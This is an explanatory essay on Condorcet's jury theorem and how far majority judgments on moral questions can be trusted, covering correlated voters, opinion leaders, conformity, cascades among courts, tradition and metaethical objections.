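# Jury theorems and the wisdom of crowds on moral questions

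## What does Condorcet's jury theorem say?

A jury theorem is a mathematical result that relates the size of a group to the chance that the group decides correctly, given certain assumptions about its members. The Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), a French mathematician and philosopher, published the oldest one in 1785 in a treatise on probability and majority voting. He showed that if every voter is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently of one another, then their majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right. Political philosophers have used this result to defend democracy, and it is a standard explanation of the wisdom of crowds.

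The usual illustrations concern matters of fact, such as whether a defendant committed the crime. But parliaments and electorates also vote on what is just or permissible, and researchers now poll large numbers of people about how a self-driving car or a chatbot ought to behave. It is much less clear whether Condorcet's reasoning applies to such questions. Condorcet himself was hopeful. In the dedication of his treatise (translated in *The French Connection*, Barnett's study of early voting theory), he credits his late friend Turgot with the view that the truths of the moral and political sciences can be as certain as those of physics, and he offers the book as an attempt to support that view by example.

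### The set-up

Suppose a group faces a question with two possible answers, exactly one of which is correct, and something other than the vote makes it correct. In a criminal trial, this standard is what the defendant did; in legislation, as Condorcet understood it, it is what would best serve the common good. There are *n* voters, an odd number so that there can be no tie. Each votes for one answer, and the group adopts the answer that gets more than half of the votes. Using a fixed rule to turn many individual judgments into one collective result is called aggregation, and majority rule is about the simplest case of it.

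Each voter has some probability *p* of picking the correct answer, called the voter's competence. In the classical version, competence is the same for everyone and greater than one half. The theorem also assumes independence, meaning that whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is. In the passage Barnett translates, Condorcet supposes that voters have equal insight and equal right-mindedness, and that none influences the others. The modern independence condition is stricter, since two people who have never met may still be misled by the same newspaper.

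Condorcet also supposed that everybody votes in good faith. This matters because the theorem is about people's judgments of what is right, which can be mistaken, rather than their preferences about what they want. The philosopher David Estlund illustrates this with an example from Rousseau in Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989), *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*. If most citizens vote on whether a measure serves the whole society, while the members of a faction vote on whether it serves the faction, the two groups are answering different questions, and adding up their votes doesn't combine their wisdom about either question.

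If each voter has a better than one-half chance of being right, and voters judge independently, the chance of a correct majority rises as the group grows and tends to 1 as *n* goes to infinity. In their handbook survey *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the first claim the growing-reliability thesis and the second the infallibility thesis. They separate the two because they think growing reliability is defensible for real groups and infallibility almost never is.

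### From three voters to ten thousand

If three voters each have competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, for a total of 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, compared with 0.6 for each voter alone.

For any odd *n* the same reasoning gives

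P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with the sum running from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*.

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum takes in every *k* that amounts to a majority. The formula yields these values:

| Number of voters | Chance of a correct majority, *p* = 0.51 | Chance of a correct majority, *p* = 0.6 |
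|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.515 | 0.648 |
| 11 | 0.527 | 0.753 |
| 25 | 0.540 | 0.846 |
| 51 | 0.557 | 0.926 |
| 101 | 0.580 | 0.979 |
| 1,001 | 0.737 | above 0.999 |
| 10,001 | 0.977 | above 0.999 |

The 84.6 percent for 25 voters at 0.6 is the figure that 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) gives. In the 0.51 column, a committee of eleven is hardly more reliable than a single member, and even a thousand voters reach the wrong answer about once in four votes.

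Some published figures overstate how reliable large groups are. In *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, Goodin and Estlund (2004) put the chance of a correct majority when *p* = 0.51 at 69 percent for 1,000 voters and 99.97 percent for 10,000. They take these numbers from a 1964 article by Brian Barry. The formula gives about 73 and 98 percent. The larger group would therefore err roughly once in 43 decisions, while the printed figure implies less than once in 3,000.

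Reliability rises at every step because two added voters are more likely to correct a wrong decision than to reverse a right one. They can change the result only if the original group was split by a single vote. In that case, two correct newcomers overturn a wrong decision and two mistaken newcomers overturn a right one. The ratio of the first probability to the second is *p* to 1 − *p*, or three to two when *p* is 0.6. When a group grows from one voter to three, for instance, the chance of correcting a wrong decision is 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144, and the chance of reversing a right one is 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, is the increase in reliability from 0.600 to 0.648. As long as *p* exceeds one half, every added pair increases reliability, though by less each time.

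The gains add up to near-certainty because of the law of large numbers, the theorem that the share of successes in many independent trials settles close to the probability of success in each. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, explain it with a fair coin. A hundred tosses may well come out 60 to 40, but a thousand are more likely to give something like 530 to 470. The absolute deviation from an even split tends to grow with the number of tosses, but it shrinks as a proportion of them. Votes from people of competence *p* are like tosses of a coin that lands on the correct answer with probability *p*, so the share of correct votes settles near *p*. If *p* is above one half, that share ends up above one half too, and the majority is right.

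How quickly this happens depends on how far *p* is from one half. The share of voters who are correct typically differs from *p* by about the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, its standard deviation. With 100 voters at 0.51, this is about five percentage points, much more than the one point by which the expected share exceeds half. With 10,000 voters, it is half a point, so the expected share is two standard deviations above half, and the majority is wrong only about 2 percent of the time. If the voters' edge over chance is a tenth as large, the group needs about a hundred times as many members to be equally reliable. To be right 99 times in 100, it needs fewer than 150 voters at 0.6 and around 13,500 at 0.51.

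### Below one half

If *p* is below one half, the same formula shows that larger groups are more likely to reach the wrong answer by majority vote. At 0.4, a single voter is right 40 percent of the time, the majority in a group of three 35.2 percent, and the majority in a group of 101 only about 2 percent. At 0.49, the majority in a group of 10,001 is almost as likely to be wrong. At exactly one half, group size makes no difference. Goodin and Estlund call the result for *p* below one half the sting in the theorem's tail, and say that it has long made democratic theorists wary of relying on the theorem.

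A completely ignorant voter should still be right half the time, so Condorcet reasoned that only prejudice could make a voter do worse than chance. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron quotes the relevant passages in his part of the exchange with Estlund and colleagues. Unlike ignorance, which scatters votes evenly, prejudice pushes them in one direction. If that direction is wrong, adding more prejudiced voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

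Condorcet also wrote that a very numerous assembly cannot consist of very enlightened people, and that on many questions its members' probability of being right will fall below one half. If so, enlarging the assembly may lower *p*, and the number of voters and their competence cannot be chosen independently. Waldron observes that there is no reason to expect the gain from numbers and the loss from lower competence to cancel exactly. Which is larger depends on the people and the question.

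Condorcet proposed two cautious remedies, though his name is now associated with trust in majorities. The first was to limit popular assemblies to matters directly concerning security, liberty and property, where he thought personal interest would enlighten everyone sufficiently. The second was to have the people choose a smaller body of better-informed representatives to make the remaining decisions. Waldron seems right to reply that the second remedy works only if people prefer representatives who are wiser than they are to ones who share their prejudices.

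### Voters who differ

In any real electorate, competence *p* varies from person to person. The chance of a correct majority still tends to 1 as the group grows, provided the votes are independent and the average competence settles at some value above one half. The proof hardly changes, because the correct share of the vote now settles near the average instead of near a common *p*. Some voters may be well below one half as long as others keep the average above it.

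For a group of fixed size, an average competence above one half does not guarantee that the majority is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose two of five voters are always right and the other three are each right one time in five. Their average competence is 0.52. The majority is correct unless all three weak voters are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The majority is therefore correct with probability 0.488, slightly worse than a coin toss. Goodin and Estlund avoid this problem by requiring that competences be spread symmetrically about their mean, but they concede in a note that this condition is stronger than it appears. With a mean of 0.7, for example, no voter can have a competence below 0.4, because symmetry would then require another voter's to be above 1.

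When competence varies, a larger group is no longer guaranteed to be more reliable. Suppose an expert is right 90 percent of the time, and two colleagues with competence 0.6 join the decision. The majority is then correct with probability 0.792, so adding the colleagues makes the decision less reliable, even though both are better than chance. A large enough crowd can still outperform the expert. In the table, a majority of 51 people with competence 0.6 is correct with probability 0.926. But reliability need not rise with each added voter, and it need not reach certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that if each new voter is better than chance but competence sinks towards one half fast enough, the reliability of the majority can fall as the group grows and end up near that of a coin toss.

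This is awkward for anyone who wants to argue from the theorem to votes for all. The obvious alternative to a large electorate is a small group of unusually competent people, and when competence varies, the larger group may not be the more reliable one. Random selection partly solves the problem. If members are drawn at random from a large pool in which everyone is better than chance, a larger group is again more reliable than a smaller one. But this result compares large and small random groups, not a large random group and a small group of experts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) mentions a different reply, that we seldom know who the more competent people are, and that signs of competence such as a university degree can mislead.

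### Correct or fair

Such arguments belong to epistemic democracy, the view that democracy is justified at least partly because it tends to reach correct decisions. List and Goodin contrast this with procedural democracy, the view that a fair procedure justifies its outcome. Pure proceduralists, as they describe them, deny that there is any right outcome apart from the one the proper procedure produces. A milder proceduralist could accept that a correct answer exists and still think that people who disagree about it are owed an equal say.

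With only two options, the disagreement is easy to miss, because nearly everyone on both sides recommends majority rule. With more than two, their recommendations begin to differ. Condorcet knew both reasons for majority rule. He wrote that societies first adopted it for the sake of peace and general utility, because authority had to be placed where the force was, and not as a means of avoiding error. His own project was to ask when it could also help avoid error.

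Every part of the theorem's set-up is harder to defend when the question is moral. Philosophers dispute whether an act can be right or wrong independently of what people think of it. If it can't, *p* is undefined, because there is no independent fact for voters to get right. Even if it can, people may be worse than chance at judging which acts are wrong, as Condorcet feared, and those who grew up with the same religion or schoolbooks may all make the same mistake. A proceduralist can accept all of this and still defend voting as a fair way to settle a disagreement. But someone who claims that the majority is probably right about a moral question has to show which of Condorcet's assumptions hold for such questions.

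## Are people's moral judgments independent enough?

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make their votes independent in the theorem's sense, since the same newspaper or schoolbook may have misled them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer that votes are independent because voters do not affect one another.

### Common causes

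In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a panel of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. The government forbids the economists to communicate so that they can't influence one another. But they all read the same published figures, and if those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will be wrong. The same will happen if they all interpret the figures with the same faulty theory, or if the weather gives the whole panel a headache. Each of these is a common cause, which is anything that influences several voters at once and so can make them err together. If one economist is wrong, that is evidence that something is misleading the whole panel, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

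People's moral judgments have many common causes. Members of a church hear the same scriptures, often from clergy who trained together. Speakers of a language share words that imply a verdict, such as "murder", and a debate may go differently depending on whether people speak of a fetus or an unborn child. The law also shapes moral opinion, since people may find it hard to see a practice as wrong if it has been legal all their lives. Schools teach a whole generation the same account of its country's wars, and newspapers and broadcasters choose which victims the public sees. Shared interests are perhaps the most troubling cause, because they can push nearly everyone in the same direction. Most people eat meat, for example, so they have a motive to conclude that it is permissible.

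None of this shows that the resulting judgments are wrong. A religion or a schoolbook can teach millions of people the same truth. Broad agreement doesn't prove dependence either. Two independent voters who are each right 90 percent of the time will agree 82 percent of the time, because both are usually right. The sign of dependence is that mistakes coincide more often than they would by chance. This is easy to measure for weather forecasters, because anyone can check who was wrong. But nobody has an undisputed list of correct moral answers, so any figure for the correlation between people's moral errors is partly guesswork.

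### How many voters is a crowd worth?

Even a mild correlation makes a great difference. Let *r* be the correlation between any two voters being right, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means they are always right or wrong together. If each voter has a 0.6 probability of being right and *r* is 0.1, learning that one voter was right raises the probability that another was right only from 0.6 to 0.64. Learning that one was wrong lowers it to 0.54.

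The effect shows in the variance of the share of correct votes, which is the square of its standard deviation. For *n* voters with the same competence and the same pairwise correlation, the variance is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

When *r* is zero, the second factor equals 1 and the variance shrinks towards nothing as the group grows. When *r* is positive, the second factor grows along with *n* and largely cancels the division by *n*. The correlated group therefore has the same variance as a smaller group of independent voters, whose size is

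*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The effective number of voters is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of voters and *r* is the correlation between their votes. For 1,000 voters and a correlation of 0.1, it is about 10. As *n* grows it approaches 1/*r*, so a million voters with the same correlation also count for about ten. At a correlation of 0.01, a thousand voters count for 91, and at 0.5 they count for two. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of about ten independent voters is right roughly three times in four, while a majority of a thousand independent voters is practically certain to be right. The same reasoning applies to the blocs of voters that Goodin and Estlund discuss, and to panels of AI models that tend to make the same mistakes.

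The formula uses the average correlation over all pairs of voters, and in some large groups that average is tiny. Suppose a million people live in households of five, and each household always votes as one, independently of the others. The effective number is still 200,000, because almost all pairs of voters belong to different households. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves more generally that a large crowd will almost certainly find the correct answer, even with considerable correlation among its members, as long as the average covariance between voters (their correlation before rescaling) becomes small as the population grows. Pivato shows that this condition can hold for people who influence one another through a social network, if the network is not too densely connected, and that it can still hold after deliberation if no individual is too influential.

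Enlarging a group helps with local influences, such as family and friends, but not with a national school curriculum or a shared language, which link every pair of citizens. To reduce that correlation, the group has to include people from other nations. A thousand people from one nation whose judgments have a pairwise correlation of 0.1 count for about ten independent people. If a hundred come from each of ten nations, with the same correlation within each nation and none between nations, they count for about 92.

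People with different biases can therefore be worth including even if they are less competent. The legal scholar Vermeule makes this point about judges in *Common-Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason* (2007), since their similar backgrounds and professional training may lead them all to err in the same direction. He reports an example by Krishna Ladha in which two people with competence 0.3 join three with competence 0.8. If the newcomers' errors are negatively correlated with the experts', the majority of five can be right every time. But this requires a more specific pattern of errors than Vermeule suggests. The five competences add up to exactly three, so the majority can be infallible only if exactly three of the five are right every time, and not just any negative correlation would ensure that. Still, it seems right that adding less competent people with different biases can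 help, and this applies to an ethics committee whose members all studied the same kind of moral philosophy.

### Repairing the theorem

Jury theorems can still be useful when people's errors have common causes. If two people's errors coincide only because both read the same misleading newspaper, then among people who have read that newspaper, one person's error gives no further information about another's. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach generalized this into the principle that correlated events that do not affect one another have common causes, and that the correlation disappears once those causes are held fixed.

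The Conditional Jury Theorem applies this idea to voting. It replaces Condorcet's independence assumption with independence given certain facts. It also assumes that, whatever those facts turn out to be, all voters are equally competent and more likely than not to be right. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right again rises toward one as the group grows.

The most common version of the theorem holds fixed only which answer is correct, which removes one source of correlation. In their handbook survey, Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that guilt may be easier to detect than innocence, or the reverse, so that all jurors do better in one kind of case. Similarly, people may be good at recognizing that a cruel act is wrong and bad at recognizing that a disgusting but harmless act is permissible. But the shared scriptures, schools and newspapers can still vary, and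 votes remain correlated through them. Independence is plausible only if all the common causes are held fixed as well.

Doing so, however, makes the competence assumption implausible, a tension Dietrich identified in 2008. People may be right more often than not across all the questions they face, but wrong more often than not in particular circumstances. In the handbook's example, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera. Jurors who see the footage will usually convict, and adding more such jurors makes a wrongful conviction more likely. A moral counterpart would be to ask people whether slavery is wrong when churches, courts and schools have defended it all their lives. Even if these people judge well on most moral matters, there is little reason to assume that each of them has a better than even chance of being right on this one.

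The competence assumption is plausible if only a few facts are held fixed, but independence then fails. Holding all the common causes fixed makes independence plausible but makes the competence assumption fail. The two assumptions do not contradict each other, but it is hard to find a realistic moral question on which both hold when the same facts are held fixed.

Dietrich and Spiekermann avoid this problem by letting voters be incompetent some of the time. Their Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem holds all the common causes fixed and requires only that circumstances be helpful more often than misleading. More exactly, for any positive amount ε, a competence of one half plus ε must be at least as probable as a competence of one half minus ε. For instance, a competence of 0.6 must occur at least as often as one of 0.4. As before, all voters must be equally competent in any given circumstances.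 Under these assumptions, larger groups are at least as reliable as smaller ones, but as groups grow, their reliability tends to the probability that circumstances are helpful plus half the probability that they are neutral, rather than to 1.

Suppose circumstances are helpful with probability 0.7, giving each voter competence 0.6, and misleading with probability 0.3, giving each voter competence 0.4. A single voter is right with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. In a huge crowd, the majority is almost certainly right in helpful circumstances and almost certainly wrong in misleading ones, so it is right about 70 percent of the time. The table compares this crowd with one whose members also have competence 0.54 but are fully independent.

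| Number of voters | Shared circumstances | Independent voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 51 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 101 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 1,001 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The two groups are almost equally reliable up to about a dozen voters. After a hundred, extra voters add almost nothing to the reliability of the group with shared circumstances. The correlation between its members is only about 0.034, too low to notice by comparing two voters, but it limits the effective number of independent voters to about 30.

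The requirement that helpful circumstances be at least as common as misleading ones at every distance from one half matters, because without it a large group can do worse than one person. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a government that consults economists on easy and difficult problems equally often. Each economist has competence 0.99 on the easy problems and 0.49 on the difficult ones, and so is right 74 percent of the time. The majority of a very large group is almost always right on easy problems and wrong on difficult ones, so it is right only about half the time, and the government would do better to ask one economist than ten thousand. This case violates the requirement because a competence of 0.49 is common and one of 0.51 never occurs.

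Average competence and correlation therefore don't determine how reliable a large crowd is. Its reliability depends on how often shared circumstances mislead it, making its members more likely to be wrong than right. If voters have an average competence of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.1, their effective number is at most ten. If their competence is about 0.755 half of the time and 0.445 the other half, the majority of a huge crowd is right 50 percent of the time. If it is about 0.65 nine times in ten and 0.135 otherwise, the majority is right 90 percent of the time. The effective number is a useful warning against relying on a crowd's size, but it doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

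On moral questions, people disagree about this very frequency. Someone who thinks a religious upbringing generally helps people see what is right will set it high for a religious electorate, while a critic of religion will set it low, and the theorem can't settle their dispute. The 70 percent in the example is also an average over many occasions. But a society has one upbringing at a time, and if that upbringing distorts its view of, say, women or foreigners, the majority may be wrong on a series of related questions.

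Changing such a crowd's circumstances can improve its judgment. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that education matters a great deal, whereas in Condorcet's version of the theorem a large enough group of barely competent voters would almost certainly be right without it. They also defend deliberation before a vote, which many theorists had worried would make voters lose their independence. In the revised theorem, any evidence that voters share becomes part of the circumstances, and their votes can still be independent given those circumstances. Discussion then helps if it makes misleading circumstances rarer and does harm if it spreads a mistake.

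### Opinion leaders

A preacher, party leader or popular broadcaster whom many people follow is also a common cause. Boland and colleagues modelled this case in 1989, with each voter copying an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judging alone. Vermeule notes the extreme case, in which nine voters in a group of ten always defer to the tenth, so only one vote counts.

Partial copying can do nearly as much damage. Suppose followers have competence 0.6 when they judge for themselves, and each copies the leader with probability 0.2. A follower is then right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 when the leader is right, but only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 when the leader is wrong. Because 0.48 is below one half, the majority of a huge crowd almost always matches the leader. If the leader has competence 0.8, the crowd does too, although it would have been almost infallible without a leader.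 Yet each follower's overall competence has risen from 0.6 to 0.64. If each follower copies with probability below one sixth, followers stay above one half even when the leader is wrong, and a large crowd remains almost certain to be right.

*Are good leaders truly good*, a study from the University of Tokyo, defines a good leader as an influential person whose opinions are likely to be correct, and concludes that such a leader may be bad for the group, while a bad leader may be good for it. The arithmetic above shows one way this can happen, since a leader with little influence leaves the crowd's independent judgment intact.

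According to Pivato, Estlund showed in 1994 that opinion leaders can also make majority rule more reliable under certain conditions. One such condition is that the followers would do worse than chance without them. A huge crowd of independent voters, each with a competence of 0.45, is almost always wrong. If each voter instead copies a leader of competence 0.7 one time in five, the crowd is right 70 percent of the time. In a small group, deference can help even when everybody is better than chance. In the earlier example of an expert with competence 0.9 and two weaker colleagues, the majority was right 79 percent of the time. If the colleagues simply followed the expert, it would be right 90 percent of the time.

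Deference is sensible when followers can tell who is more competent. Patients can ask how often a surgeon's operations succeed, but a moral authority has no comparable record that both admirers and critics accept. People also often choose moral authorities because they already agree with them.

### Conformity and virtue signalling

People also follow one another without any leader. The philosopher Neil Levy has defended virtue signalling, which he takes to mean contributing to public moral discussion in order to appear morally respectable. He argues that when many people confidently condemn something, their numbers and confidence are evidence that it deserves condemnation. The jury theorem would strengthen his case if these people judged independently, since a large majority should then be very reliable even if each person is only slightly better than chance. Hill and Garner argue in *Virtue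 Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that people conform too much in such settings for the theorem to apply.

Part of their evidence concerns people who hide what they think. Gilens, Sniderman and Kuklinski compared direct survey questions about affirmative action with indirect ones designed to reveal concealed attitudes. They found that 30 percent of Americans concealed their opposition, including 41 percent of liberals and 14 percent of conservatives. Alexander Janus found that 26 percent of liberals openly supported restricting immigration, compared with 71 percent when he measured support indirectly. These studies are mainly about sincerity, and some of the attitudes they uncovered may be preferences rather than moral judgments. But they also bear on independence, because someone who hides an opinion to agree with others adds no judgment of their own.

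Sincere conformity is harder to detect. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people comparing the lengths of lines made mistakes 1 percent of the time when they were alone. When several confederates of the experimenter gave the same wrong answer first, the error rate rose to 37 percent. A later meta-analysis found that people conformed about as much when the group would not learn their answers, which suggests that many of them took the group's opinion as evidence. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) asked people a moral question in private, then in a group of confederates who disagreed with them, then in private again. In the group, 80 percent of participants changed their view, and they did not return to their original view afterwards. Hill and Garner infer that these participants were probably not just pretending to agree.

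Levy replied to part of this in advance. He points out that hardly anyone accepts whatever a guru says, and that even young children reject implausible claims from a parent. Another defender of virtue signalling, Evan Westra, adds that people are good at finding faults in other people's arguments, so bad moral claims meet resistance. Hill and Garner accept that people discriminate to some degree, but doubt that it is enough. They argue that people look for faults mainly in the views of rival groups and go easier on their own group's views. In Westra's account of how moral norms spread, a few sincere reformers propose a norm, people who care about their reputation broadcast it, and the wider public adopts it because so many seem to approve. Hill and Garner object that, if this is right, only the reformers may have judged for themselves.

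Another objection is that if about 40 percent of liberals conceal their views on such topics, the theorem could still be applied to the 60 percent who don't. Hill and Garner reply that honest people may have adopted their opinions from friends or experts, and that anyone who relies on the theorem has to show that they didn't. They are right that honest opinions aren't necessarily independent. But they also insist that the theorem requires every voter to be independent, which is true only of Condorcet's version. Ladha's and Pivato's results allow some dependence, so it matters how much there is and whom people copy. If 400 people in a crowd of 1,000 copy the majority view of the other 600, who judge independently, the result of the vote is exactly as reliable as the majority view of the 600, although the size of the majority is misleading. If the 400 all copy one celebrity instead, the celebrity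 may decide the result.

Hill and Garner acknowledge that none of the experiments they cite measures this for real moral controversies, but their evidence makes it unreasonable to treat ten thousand similar posts as ten thousand independent judgments. They point out that the loudest people online are often a minority. In June 2020, 31 percent of Americans supported the slogan "Defund the police" and 58 percent opposed it, so anyone who trusts the majority should have sided with the quieter group. The label "virtue signalling" is partisan, since critics on the right mostly apply it to the left, but Hill and Garner would apply their argument to conservatives who conform in the same way.

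### Learning from other countries

If people in one society share too many influences, it seems natural to consult other societies. In *The Law of Other States*, Posner and Sunstein (2006) use the jury theorem to ask when courts should do so. American state courts regularly look at one another's decisions, but the US Supreme Court's references to foreign law have been highly controversial. Posner and Sunstein treat each state as a voter and argue that if a large majority of well-motivated states have made a decision because of a certain belief, a court has good reason to think the belief is correct.

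Posner and Sunstein set three conditions. First, each state's law must reflect a judgment based on its own information. A law that records a bargain between interest groups, for example, is poor evidence about what is just. Second, the states must be relevantly similar, because a punishment that is excessive in a country with secure prisons might not be excessive everywhere. Third, the states must decide independently instead of copying one another. Posner and Sunstein conclude that these conditions give qualified support to the practice among American states and raise some questions about the Supreme Court's use of foreign law. *On learning from others*, which restates the argument, adds a caution about systematically biased courts.

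The more similar jurisdictions are, the less independent their decisions tend to be. American states resemble one another closely, which makes their decisions relevant to each other, but they also share a language, a federal constitution and a legal profession. Distant countries share fewer influences, but they may be answering a different question. Foreign decisions are probably most informative at some intermediate level of similarity, though the theorem gives no way to find it.

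Copying is the more serious objection. Many former colonies inherited their criminal codes from Britain or France, and countries also adopt model laws and sign the same treaties. Forty countries with the same rule may then represent only a handful of separate decisions. Even sensible courts can produce the same problem by learning from one another. Suppose courts decide the same question in turn. Each sees all earlier decisions and has a private judgment that is right with probability 0.6. If the first two agree, the third should follow them, because two judgments outweigh its own. The fourth and every later court should do the same. Economists call this an informational cascade. If the first two disagree, they cancel out and the process begins again with the third. The eventual consensus is right with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 percent, however many courts join it. A majority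 of 101 courts that decided independently would be right about 98 percent of the time.

A court can guard against this by checking how each country reached its decision. A legislature that translated a neighbor's statute adds very little evidence, but one that held hearings and gave its own reasons adds some, even if it knew what its neighbors had done.

### Deferring to the past

*Courts of many minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin 2012) examines this sequential influence among both past and foreign courts. Respect for tradition often rests on a similar argument about numbers. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, thought that individuals do better to rely on the accumulated wisdom of ages than on their own limited reason. In terms of the jury theorem, each generation that keeps a practice counts as a vote for it, so a practice that has lasted for centuries has a large majority.

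Vermeule objects that this argument undermines itself. If people keep a practice because earlier generations did, they add no independent judgment, and the tradition becomes a cascade. It may be sensible for each generation to defer, since past generations together seem to know more than any individual does. But if every generation defers, the tradition contains little more than the judgment of the people who started it. Vermeule calls this the Burkean paradox. In *Many-Minds Arguments in Legal Theory* (2009), he lists the temptation to free-ride on other people's thinking among the reasons why more minds can be worse than fewer.

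A defender of tradition might reply that few people defer completely. Vermeule cites a more moderate view from the constitutional scholar David Strauss, that people should give an inherited practice the benefit of the doubt but abandon it if they are quite confident that it is wrong. Each generation that keeps the practice then contributes some judgment, because it might have rejected it. How much this adds depends on whether people were free to object. Survival is stronger evidence for a practice that faced open criticism than for one whose critics risked prison, and for much of history it was dangerous to question the prevailing religion or the subjection of women.

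Vermeule also takes up the point, made by Pascal and Bentham, that the living have more experience to draw on than the people we call the ancients, because the living have seen how earlier decisions turned out. A generation that defers to its ancestors may therefore be replacing its own judgment with a less informed one, as well as adding no independent votes.

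## Is there a correct moral answer for a crowd to find?

Copying and a shared upbringing can make a crowd less reliable, but only if the question has a correct answer. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg doubts that most questions democracies decide have correct answers. Others believe that moral questions do have correct answers but disagree about what makes them correct. In *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, the philosopher Schamberger (2021) argues that Condorcet's theorem fails on each account of correctness that its defenders have proposed.

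### A standard that comes before the vote

If the correct answer were whatever the majority chose, the majority would always be right, and enlarging the group could not improve its decisions. Individuals could also count as competent without thinking about the question. If three people voted by tossing coins, each would be on the winning side three times in four, and so would count as 75 percent competent.

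A jury theorem therefore needs a standard of correctness that does not depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the standard must not depend on the group's size or deliberation either. The standard can still depend on people. Constructivists hold that people's attitudes or agreements create moral facts, and a jury theorem can use such facts if they existed before the decision. For example, a village may have long agreed that everyone who uses the well must help to clean it. If the villagers vote on whether a family has broken this rule, they can get the answer wrong, even though they made the rule. If they are deciding for the first time whether newcomers owe any work, and the vote itself creates the rule, there is no earlier fact for them to get wrong. Many real votes fall between these cases, because a long referendum campaign can change the values that people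 then vote on.

Sometimes the question put to voters is ambiguous. In the encyclopedia's example of a presidential election, voters might be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, defends the view that at least some votes are meant to identify the policy that best promotes the public good, but first has to examine several notions of the public good, and a policy can be correct on one and incorrect on another.

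In their book *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann consider the simpler option of applying the theorem only to questions of fact, such as whether longer prison sentences deter burglars. They conclude that nobody can separate facts from values sharply enough in practice. Schamberger adds that it is usually better to leave purely factual questions to experts. Legislators have to weigh facts and values together, as in a pandemic, and he grants that pooling many people's knowledge probably helps most with such mixed questions.

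### Three possible standards

Estlund avoids choosing a theory of morality by relying on a minimal notion of moral truth. Goodin and Spiekermann instead name three theories, and think that any of them, or a combination, would make the theorem relevant to politics. The theorem could then apply, for example, to a vote on whether doctors may help terminally ill patients to die.

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone believes or wants. On this view, if it is wrong to help these patients die, it is wrong even in a country where everyone approves of it, and a vote to permit it is a mistake. Goodin and Spiekermann define realism more loosely, requiring only that there be facts about what is morally valuable and that these extend to politics. Schamberger adds, as realists generally do, that the facts are independent of people's attitudes, and his argument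 depends on this.

According to moral conventionalism, communities create their own moral norms. The correct vote is then the one that follows the community's prevailing norms, so it may be right to permit assisted dying in one country and to forbid it in another. Goodin and Spiekermann mean norms that people generally endorse on reflection, which requires fairly broad agreement.

Moral majoritarianism is meant for communities without such agreement. Different options are then correct from different citizens' points of view, and the community should choose the one that is correct from the larger group's. Goodin and Spiekermann add that there must be limits to stop the majority from becoming tyrannical. These limits are awkward for the theory because they look like the moral facts that realists believe in if they apply regardless of what the majority thinks, and the majority can remove them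 if they rest on its values.

A majority can be wrong even under conventionalism and majoritarianism, because a community's prevailing norms and the values most of its members hold exist before the vote, and voters can misjudge what these recommend. For example, someone who cares a great deal about personal freedom may vote against assisted dying without noticing the conflict. All three theories therefore provide a standard that a majority could fail to meet. Goodin and Spiekermann also keep the standard modest. They count a decision as correct if it selects the best option on the agenda, even if a better one exists that nobody has proposed.

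### Why do democracies disagree?

Schamberger argues that the theorem does not fit any of these theories. His argument about realism has the following steps:

1. If moral realism is true, moral facts do not differ from country to country or keep changing over time.
2. If a large electorate or parliament satisfies the conditions of the jury theorem, it almost always chooses the correct option.
3. So if realism is true and democracies generally satisfy the conditions, they will almost always make the same decisions on the same moral questions.
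4. In fact they often make opposite decisions, and majorities often change their minds.
5. So if realism is true, democracies do not generally satisfy the conditions.

A parliament with 600 members illustrates the third step. If the members are independent and each is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99 percent of the time, so two such parliaments would disagree on fewer than 2 questions in 100. Yet some parliaments have legalized same-sex marriage, euthanasia or certain drugs while others have refused, and democracies also differ over abortion and capital punishment.

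Schamberger accepts that democracies agree on many things, including freedom of religion and the abolition of slavery, and that they are probably right about them. But he disputes the general claim that real democracies are likely to reach correct decisions. His argument also leaves open which condition fails. He mostly doubts that voters are competent, but step 5 would be equally true if they were competent but not independent.

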